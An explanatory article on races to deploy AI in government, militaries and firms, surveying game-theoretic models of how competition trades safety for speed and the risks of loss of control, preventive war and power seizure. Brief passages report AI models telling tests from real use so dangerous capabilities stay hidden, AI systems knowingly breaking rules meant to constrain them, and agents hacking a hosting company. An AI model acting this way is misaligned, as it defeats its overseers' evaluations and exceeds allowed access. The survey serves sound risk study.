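# Races to deploy AI in government and the military: whether the winner takes all, and whether racing raises catastrophic risk

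## What a winner-takes-all race is and what catastrophes it might cause

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies gain by building or deploying an advanced AI system before their rivals. Political scientists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the winner would gain nearly everything and keep it, and about how much racing raises the risk of a catastrophe.

Suppose two rival states have each built an AI system that reads sensor data and intelligence reports and recommends actions to military commanders. Testing will take another six months. Each government can wait for the results or put the system into its command posts now. Deploying early may help its commanders understand the situation better and decide faster than the enemy's, but they would be using a system with undiscovered faults. Neither government knows what the other will choose, and each fears a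 crisis in which only the other side has such a system.

The faults matter more because people tend to rely too heavily on such systems. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of the same over-reliance among leaders in a crisis. Waiting out the six months would not entirely remove the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI models now often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities can stay hidden until the system is in service.

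### Three separate races

The two governments in this example are racing to deploy AI in their armed forces. In public debate, people often treat this as part of the race to develop the most capable AI, which is mainly between technology companies. States can also race to deploy AI in civil government, including tax offices, courts, welfare agencies and police forces. In that setting, "AI governance" means using AI to govern, rather than the more common meaning of rules for AI.

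A state can lead in one of these races and trail in another. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point to evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models while China may care more about spreading models widely. Even when a country builds the best model, its army and ministries still have to buy the system, connect it to their own data and retrain their staff before they can use it. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who expect steps like these to slow the effects of even brilliant inventions.

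Much of the literature still blurs the distinction, though Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat the military and corporate races separately in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Abraham and colleagues combine the gains from development and adoption into a single number, which they list as a limitation of their model. A conclusion about who will build superintelligence first is therefore little help, on its own, in deciding whether an army should rush its command software.

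### Prize, lead and decisive advantage

The prize in a race is what the first to arrive gains over those who come later. For a company, the prize is mostly profit. For an army, it is military advantage, and for a government that automates its administration, it may be political control. A race is winner-takes-all if the first to arrive gets nearly the whole prize and keeps it.

Few contests are that extreme. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a team centred on the philosophy institute of KU Leuven, uses a scale from 0, where the winner has no advantage over the loser, to 1, where the winner takes all. Benefits that spill over to the loser, such as new medicines, lower the value. Hostility between the rivals and quick conversion of the technology into military power raise it.

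The lead is the distance between the front-runner and the next rival, in months or in measured capability. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the example of overwhelming the others militarily. Most claims that AI could give someone such an advantage are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

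According to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), superintelligence would deliver a decisive military advantage only if two conditions held. First, military capability would have to jump. If it climbed gradually, other states could run their own projects and stay roughly level, or could see the danger early and interfere. Second, the system would have to break nuclear deterrence, leaving a nuclear-armed rival unable to threaten credible retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, doubts that this second condition can hold, because states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Software that gives one side's commanders somewhat better advice meets neither condition.

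The safety trade-off is the speed that a developer or user gives up by taking precautions. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability because checks and staged releases reduce risk but slow progress. In the command-post example, the delay is six months. The 2013 race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman rests on the same trade-off. But haste does not always save time. Abraham and colleagues note that hurried development could cause minor accidents, and a public backlash could then stall the whole effort.

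### When the prize exists only in belief

A race may be winner-takes-all in fact, or the parties may only believe that it is. Nobody knows beforehand what the winner will gain, so this belief can easily be wrong. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives several reasons why a winner might not keep a monopoly: spies could steal the work, others could make the same discovery independently, or the technology could spread. Governments have to choose before anyone can observe how long a lead would last in systems that do not yet exist.

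A government acts on the payoffs it expects, so merely believing that the winner takes all can make it rush. If two general staffs both think that the first army to deploy AI will win the next war, both will cut testing short, even if deploying first would really give only a three-week advantage. In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example about superintelligence, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. If the United States cares above all about its own survival, it will then build the system despite a one-in-ten risk to humanity. These are all Washington's estimates, so an exaggerated fear of China would lead to the same decision as a well-founded one.

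Some prominent people hold the strong form of the belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have complete dominance over states without it. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to actors associated with the United States. They also fear that China may feel compelled to join in if the story becomes widely accepted. A mistaken belief could therefore start a real race, though it would not increase the advantage gained by winning.

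### Three catastrophes

Loss of control is a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. It is a shared catastrophe, meaning that it harms every party no matter who caused it. Bengio and colleagues name three ingredients: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Competition most directly affects the third. Limits on what a system may access and do without permission slow work down, so a deployer who expects a lasting advantage from early adoption has reason to drop them. For example, an army might first use AI in a command post only as an adviser, which can do little by itself, and then let it issue orders so that the army can react faster than its enemy.

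A race also takes time and money away from research on how to control AI. Katzke and Futerman add that methods of control are least likely to keep up with the kind of jump in capability that a decisive advantage requires. Experts disagree widely about how likely all this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. There is at least evidence that some AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

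Rivals could go to war even if no AI system malfunctions. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may start a preventive war while it still can. In the war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024), strong safety efforts often failed because the states that were behind started a conflict. War could also start by mistake. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides may overrate their own strength, and automated warfare leaves less time to discover the error. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) collects expert papers on whether the greatest risks lie in this ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid race itself. There are also reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and Rendall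 and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over what looks like harmless research, unless AI capability were plainly growing explosively.

The third catastrophe is the seizure of lasting power by the winner. The AI works as its controllers wish, and they may use it against other states or their own citizens. Katzke and Futerman reason that whoever controls a system able to defeat foreign armies (one company, a project leader, part of the security services) would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A race raises this risk because it favours speed and secrecy over public oversight. Deploying AI in civil government could also contribute, if software replaces officials who might have refused an unlawful order.

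Of these catastrophes, only lasting domination requires that the winner actually gain a decisive advantage. Preventive war requires only that a rival fear this outcome, and loss of control requires only enough haste, whatever its cause. Evidence that no winner could take all would therefore remove much of the worry about domination, but the other two dangers would remain for as long as governments believed that a winner could.

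A measure against one catastrophe can also worsen another. Merging rival projects removes the competition that makes them hurry, but it concentrates power in one organisation. It may also invite an attack, since a centralised project is easier to destroy with a single strike. Katzke and Futerman argue that spying lets a rival keep pace and shrinks the lead, but that keeping spies out gives the rival more reason to use force. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a large lead so that it can use part of it for safety. That would ease the trade-off between speed and safety, but it would also alarm China, and Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

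### The prisoner's dilemma

Even two governments that understand all this may both deploy too early. Game theorists explain such results with the idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected than if both did.

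Abraham and colleagues apply the idea to two countries developing AGI, and their formulas also fit the command-post case. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If one state waits and the other rushes, the one that waits has a 25% chance of being first. If both wait or both rush, each has a 50% chance. If either state rushes, the added danger gives both an expected loss of 1. These values are illustrative. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff, and the second is State 2's.

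| | State 2 waits | State 2 deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 waits** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State 1 deploys early** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If State 2 waits, State 1 gets 7 by rushing and 6 by waiting. If State 2 rushes, State 1 gets 5 by rushing and 3 by waiting. Rushing is better in both cases, and State 2 reasons the same way. So both rush and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both waited.

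Let *A* be the value of being first, *B* the value of being second, *x* the chance that a waiting state still beats a rushing one, and *c* the shared cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. In the table the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which exceeds the shared cost of 1. Waiting becomes the best reply to a rival who waits if second place is worth 8 instead of 2, which lowers the left side to 0.5, or if the shared cost rises from 1 to 3. In either case mutual waiting is an equilibrium, but so is mutual rushing, because a state that expects its rival to rush still prefers to rush. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and here the obstacle to mutual waiting is mistrust. Whether a state thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game can therefore depend on how much it believes the winner takes.

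Several writers deny that the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman hold that the dangers are so great that each state would prefer to abstain if it could trust the other to do so. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates that if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a risk of doom above 10% is enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium. Much of the disagreement is about whether restraint means stopping or slowing. In the post's calculation, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so it doesn't matter how bad losing the race would be. Abraham and colleagues assume that cautious countries still build AGI, only more slowly, so one of them still comes second and the size of the prize still matters.

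No single kind of evidence can settle these questions. Researchers can use a model to work out what follows from assumed payoffs, but not to check whether those payoffs are right. Experiments record how people or language models choose under controlled conditions, where no country is at risk. Past races involved real governments and real stakes, but there are few cases and the technologies were different. The conduct of today's companies, armies and administrations is the most direct evidence of whether competition makes them less cautious, but it is much weaker evidence of how often reduced caution leads to catastrophe.

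## Models of a single race: why rivals trade safety for speed

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state could only wait or rush, but real developers can also decide how much testing to skip, and they often do not know how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) includes both features in a short model, which several later models of AI races extend. The race has a single round, in which every team makes one choice and then one team wins.

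### Choosing how much safety to give up

In this model, *n* teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never build their AIs.

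A team that wins and avoids a disaster gets a payoff of 1, while a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster and the race is winner-takes-all. Rivals who do not hate each other can still have high enmity if second place is worth little.

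The limit *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with haste. A team that drops every precaution adds at most 1 to its score. If capabilities range up to 10, that will seldom change who wins. If they range only up to 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on haste, and teams take almost no precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In this case, all teams face the same decision and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*.

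Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. A safe win is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's safe win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning instead of losing brings it *es*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *εes*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until gain and cost are equal:

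*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, they take complete precautions.

With two teams, *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. Both teams have made the same cuts to safety, so each still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. A team in a crowded race would seldom have won anyway, so its own haste seldom leaves it worse off, while an extra bit of speed is worth as much as in a two-team race.

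### Why knowledge can make a race more dangerous

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway and can afford to be careful. A weak team has little to lose by cutting precautions. If each team weighs gain against cost as before, but for its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, this is half its capability. The overall risk of disaster, as long as *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, is

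1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)),

where *nµ* means *n* times *µ*. In the two-team example this is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the strongest team's lead over the next, *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If the rival lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, and the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if *Δ* is larger than *e*. At *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead takes a 70% risk of disaster, while one who is a full point ahead takes none.

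Averaged over all possible capabilities, with *µ* = 1.5, the risks of disaster are:

| | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

When teams don't know their own strength, they all choose the same level of caution, since none can tell whether it needs to sacrifice safety for speed. When each team knows only its own strength, the weak ones do so, and one of them wins whenever all the others are weak too. When every team's strength is public, even a very strong team sacrifices safety if a rival is close behind.

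The difference grows as skill becomes more important. With *µ* = 4, two teams and *e* = 1, the same formulas give risks of 0%, 8% and 23%, because it is rarer for every team to be weak than for the top two to be close. At lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the last row of the table. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

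Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for any real race, so these percentages indicate whether a change raises or lowers the risk, not how large the risk is.

### When the better team can lose

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Two states race for a powerful and dangerous military technology, and either can win by luck. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

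exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better score becomes certain to win and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because when luck may cancel an advantage, a state has little reason to give up safety for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. A race could therefore become more dangerous as the technology matures. They warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could increase the danger unnecessarily.

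Luck also weakens the argument for secrecy. With *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. If a small advantage settles the race, two states that know they are evenly matched have a strong reason to cut safety precautions. If luck matters more, both can see that cutting precautions would gain them little, so they restore them. A state that knows only that it is weak changes its behaviour less. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge at any value of *m*, but it is hard to see how a government could choose to stay ignorant of its own abilities.

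Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with past races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a state taking risks because it thinks it is behind. The example fits the model only loosely, because the Americans were wrong about their rival, whereas states in the model have no false beliefs, and because the race mainly produced more missiles rather than less carefully tested ones.

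The basic versions of both models also assume that only the winner uses the technology. This assumption matters more for armed forces, because an army that comes second will usually deploy its system too, with whatever faults it has. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. If the winner's and loser's precautions affect the risk equally, the risk rises from 25% to 62.5% in the two-team example where neither team knows its capability and luck plays no part. By this reasoning, a race can be more dangerous when both sides use the technology than when only the winner does, even if the prize is the same size.

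### Laggards that gamble

The formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a large lead leaves room for safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, qualifies that argument. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it knows enough to deploy more safely.

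If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A clear lead is then safer than a close race, as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard deploys the technology early, because gambling now gives it a better chance than continuing a race it is likely to lose. If the laggard catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a technology it understands better, which lowers the shared risk.

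The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and the best score always wins. A team more than a full point behind cannot win even by dropping all precautions, so it has no reason to do so. If the trailing team has some chance of success at any moment, a wide lead no longer guarantees that it will stay cautious. In that case, a large American lead in AI could make China more careful or more reckless, depending on how hostile the two countries were and how well China's existing systems worked.

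Making a weapon safer can also increase the total danger in this model. Both states might hold back the most powerful version because it would probably malfunction. If researchers make that version somewhat safer, the states may decide that deploying it is worth the risk. Economists call this risk compensation. If the states would have deployed the weapon anyway, the same improvement reduces the danger.

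### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

Companies also have to decide whether to test first or release at once. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms over two periods. A firm can release its AI in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Releasing the system reveals to everyone whether it is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm pays its share of the damage and withdraws it. If it is safe, the firm keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, even after its rival enters. Early firms may have this advantage because their users' data help them improve the product, and because customers find it hard or expensive to switch.

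Here is a case with illustrative numbers. Each system has a 40% chance of being unsafe. The two are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and tests reveal the truth perfectly. A safe system earns 1 per period for whoever has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 2. Releasing without a test is a bad bet by itself, with an expected first-period payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If both firms test, they share the market when the system turns out to be safe, and each expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A firm that releases alone loses 0.2 on average in the first period and expects 0.6*k* in the second. If the second period counts as much as the first, one firm's expected payoffs are:

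| Early firm's later share, *k* | Both test | It releases, rival tests | It tests, rival releases | Both release | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6** | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Both test |
| **0.75** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Both test, or both release |
| **0.9** | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Both release |

When an early release secures 90% of the later market, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both release untested systems. At 75%, they are in a coordination game, and if both release untested systems, Choi and colleagues attribute it to fear of missing out. At 60%, each firm does better by testing, whatever its rival does. So a first-mover advantage can be real but may be too small to cause a reckless race.

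Firms are more tempted to release early when their systems are similar. The larger market share an early firm gains is valuable only if the rival's system is also safe, since otherwise the early firm would have the market to itself anyway. When systems are similar, if one is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too. This may often be the case for AI products, many of which are built on a few similar models. Holding firms liable for more of the damage helps, but competition can still lead them to release too early, even when liability makes their joint interest match society's.

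Competition can also delay releases. Suppose that private tests reveal nothing and *k* is 0.6. A firm that releases alone expects a payoff of 0.16, while a rival that waits, and follows only if the first release goes well, expects 0.24. Each would rather let the other go first. Choi and colleagues find that fewer firms may then release early than would maximise their joint profit. As the probability that the systems are unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from premature release to too little early release. When that probability is high enough, no firm would release early, with or without competition.

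Waiting to see how a rival's system performs can slow a race only if the side that waits can see the results and survive them. An army might learn a great deal when a rival's command software fails in an exercise, if the rival cannot hide the failure. It could learn nothing useful from a trial that ended in loss of control. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period without further harm, so the option to wait and watch offers little reassurance about irreversible catastrophes.

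### More firms, more speed

Competition among many firms may shift resources away from safety even if the industry's total resources don't grow. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show this with a model that holds the total fixed. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm's progress toward AGI.

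If a company with no rivals split into four, each with a quarter of its chips and staff, AGI would arrive sooner and be more likely to end in catastrophe, even though the total resources were the same. By going faster, the original company could only bring its own success forward. Each of the four could also beat the others to AGI, so each would move resources from safety to speed.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the winner, that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The winner expects 0.6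 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody built AGI but better than the −8 it would expect if a rival built it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about states, that if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first, delay offers no protection against it. The argument depends mainly on that condition. If a firm or state could slow its rivals or make them more careful by staying out, doing so would lower the chance of ruin. It would then have to weigh that benefit against its chance of winning the prize.

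The critical number of firms also matters for policy. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at that number. In an industry with few firms, some of the extra resources can go to safety and reduce the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm in such an industry but help in a crowded one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see some merit in consolidation, a cautious public project and credible promises to slow down. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will go slower, they should slow down too.

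### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A firm in such a race hurries because it wants the prize and because others bear part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two causes with a numerical scenario. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months to get there and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research effort at the level best for all three together, they would take 69 months and run a 4.1% risk.

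The share of this gap in risk that comes from the contest for the prize depends on the order of Gan's calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of it. That average falls to 44% when the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These figures are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose that speed. The calculation therefore shows how much competition for the prize would be needed to explain such a race, not that labs will race this fast. If the takeoff were shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk were below about 11.8%, no strength of competition would make the labs choose the assumed research effort.

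Gan also relaxes the assumption that going slower always makes a project safer. In Armstrong's model, each point of safety lowers a project's score by exactly one point. In Gan's, a month of delay gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safer, but it also adds a month of exposure to the systems already in use. If that exposure were the only danger, and the risk per month did not change with the systems' capability, going slower would increase the total risk. Spending more on safety can only partly substitute for going slower. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the racing scenario would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

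None of these models covers precautions that help a team win. If commanders refuse to use software that fails in exercises, for example, more testing could bring an army's system into service sooner. Rivals would then compete partly on safety, and the pressure to cut it would weaken or disappear.

Gan finds that if every lab published its research findings immediately, none could pull ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This differs from the warning about public knowledge because teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues learn how strong their rivals are but gain no means of catching up. Real publication would fall between the two, since labs release their work late and withhold some of it.

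### Sharing the prize

If rivals hurry mainly to win the prize, dividing it should make them more careful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine this idea by adding a promise to Armstrong's model. Before the race, every firm agrees that the winner will give a share *τ* of its profits to good causes. A second number, *d*, measures how much worse the firms regard a donation than keeping the money. At *d* = 0 they value both equally, and at *d* = 1 a donation is worth no more to them than a disaster. The firms then behave as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

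*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

Losers value the winner's donations as much as the winner does, so they lose less by coming second. If *e* is 1, *d* is 0 and the firms pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.5, which is the change from the first row to the last row of the table of disaster risks. With two firms and *µ* = 1.5, the risk drops from 25% to zero if the firms know no capabilities, and from 52% to 30% if they know them all.

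The firms can gain even if they care less about the causes than about their own profits. With *d* = 0.4, a pledge of half the prize reduces effective enmity to 0.625. If all capabilities are public, the risk of disaster falls from 52% to 36%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.35, because the lower risk is worth more to the firms than the profits the winner gives away. Bova and colleagues find that this incentive to join is strongest when the race is most dangerous.

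No firm wants to make such a promise alone, so the paper suggests that it take effect only once every competitor has signed. The paper also assumes that firms calculate their best choice exactly, but it notes that firms often neglect safety too in an evolutionary model by Han and colleagues, where they learn by copying others.

Even a generous pledge to share the prize does not remove the danger of a close race. If two firms know that they are equally capable, each drops all its precautions unless effective enmity is zero. The pledge also requires a prize that the winner can divide. Profits are easy to divide, but a state cannot give its rival half of a military advantage and stay as far ahead. Finally, the winner has to pay after the race, when a company with a powerful enough AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

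## Models in which rivals watch and respond: when restraint holds

Each team in Armstrong's model chooses its level of caution once, but real AI companies can slow down, see whether their competitors do the same, and speed up again if they do not. A company tempted to speed up while others hold back must consider how they will react, and this can make restraint stable in a race that would otherwise be reckless.

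*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. The two economists published it in September 2026, when several heads of American AI companies were publicly calling for slower development.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that moves at full speed for two years gains two units. The more capable firm sets the frontier. Safety research and public institutions advance at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1. At *g* = 0.5, they can keep up with a frontier that moves at half speed.

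There is no risk while the frontier stays at or below this safety threshold. Above it, both firms face the same yearly hazard rate for a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the hazard at once, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety work catches up with them.

A firm's profit rises by *α* for each unit of its own capability and falls by *β* for each unit of its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when they advance together. A lead is valuable, but the leader never takes the whole prize.

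Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, firms that are level advance along the threshold at speed *g*, and a firm that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up.

### When both firms gain from pacing

The simplest case has a constant hazard *λ* whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level and exactly on it. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β* a year, but each year they risk losing everything. If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), without risk. At a discount rate of *r*, the value of each path, as a multiple of current yearly profit, is:

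racing: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. If *α* − *β* is 0.04 a year and *g* is 0.5, profits grow by 4% a year in a race and by 2% under pacing. Both firms then do at least as well by pacing as by racing if the hazard is 2% a year or more.

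A hazard of 2% a year means an 18% chance of disaster over ten years, which is a lot of danger to accept for two points of growth. The boundary is that high because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

Below the boundary, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm could race on its own and be sure of at least what it would get if both raced, which is more than it gets from pacing.

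### Why a shared benefit is not enough

Above the boundary, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing may be one too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. To see the gap between the two boundaries, let *α* be 0.10 and *β* 0.06, so that the difference is still 0.04. The second boundary is then 5% a year. With a discount rate of 8%, the firms face these choices:

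| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 16.7 | 20.0 | Racing |
| **3%** | 16.7 | 14.3 | Both |
| **6%** | 16.7 | 10.0 | Pacing |

At 3%, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can still end up racing. If both slow down, each loses five points of growth from its own slower progress and regains three because its rival is also slower, for a net loss of two points. A firm that slows down alone loses all five.

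Suppose a firm is ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. Dropping to the pace of safety work would let the firm avoid a 3% hazard but would reduce its growth by five points, so it keeps racing. If the hazard is above 5%, the firm would slow down for a while, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is level or behind has no such reason to slow down, because its racing rival would still set the frontier and the hazard would stay the same.

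Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that holds back until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its head start for only a short period of safety. In their example, its payoff is then 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning. This 1.5% loss is enough to make racing the better reply to a rival that races. Between the two boundaries, the firms are therefore in a coordination game, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

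Both firms can sustain pacing here if each threatens to race forever after any departure from it. This threat is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the second boundary. Under that condition, it works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as racing. The threat therefore doesn't extend restraint to hazards below 2%.

Pacing also has to start early enough. Suppose the hazard is 3% and two equally advanced firms have already passed the threshold. With the values above, they would be willing to pause for up to about 3.4 years while safety work caught up. If catching up would take longer, the lost growth and the danger during the pause would outweigh the later safety, and both firms would keep racing even if they trusted each other completely.

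### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety work favours pacing, because firms that keep to its speed give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the boundaries fall from 2% to 1% and from 5% to 2.5%. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work moves almost as fast as the firms can, provided the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Racing firms then pull away from the threshold so slowly that they run little risk for a long time.

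A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience does too if the danger grows as the race goes on, because patient firms give more weight to the later years.

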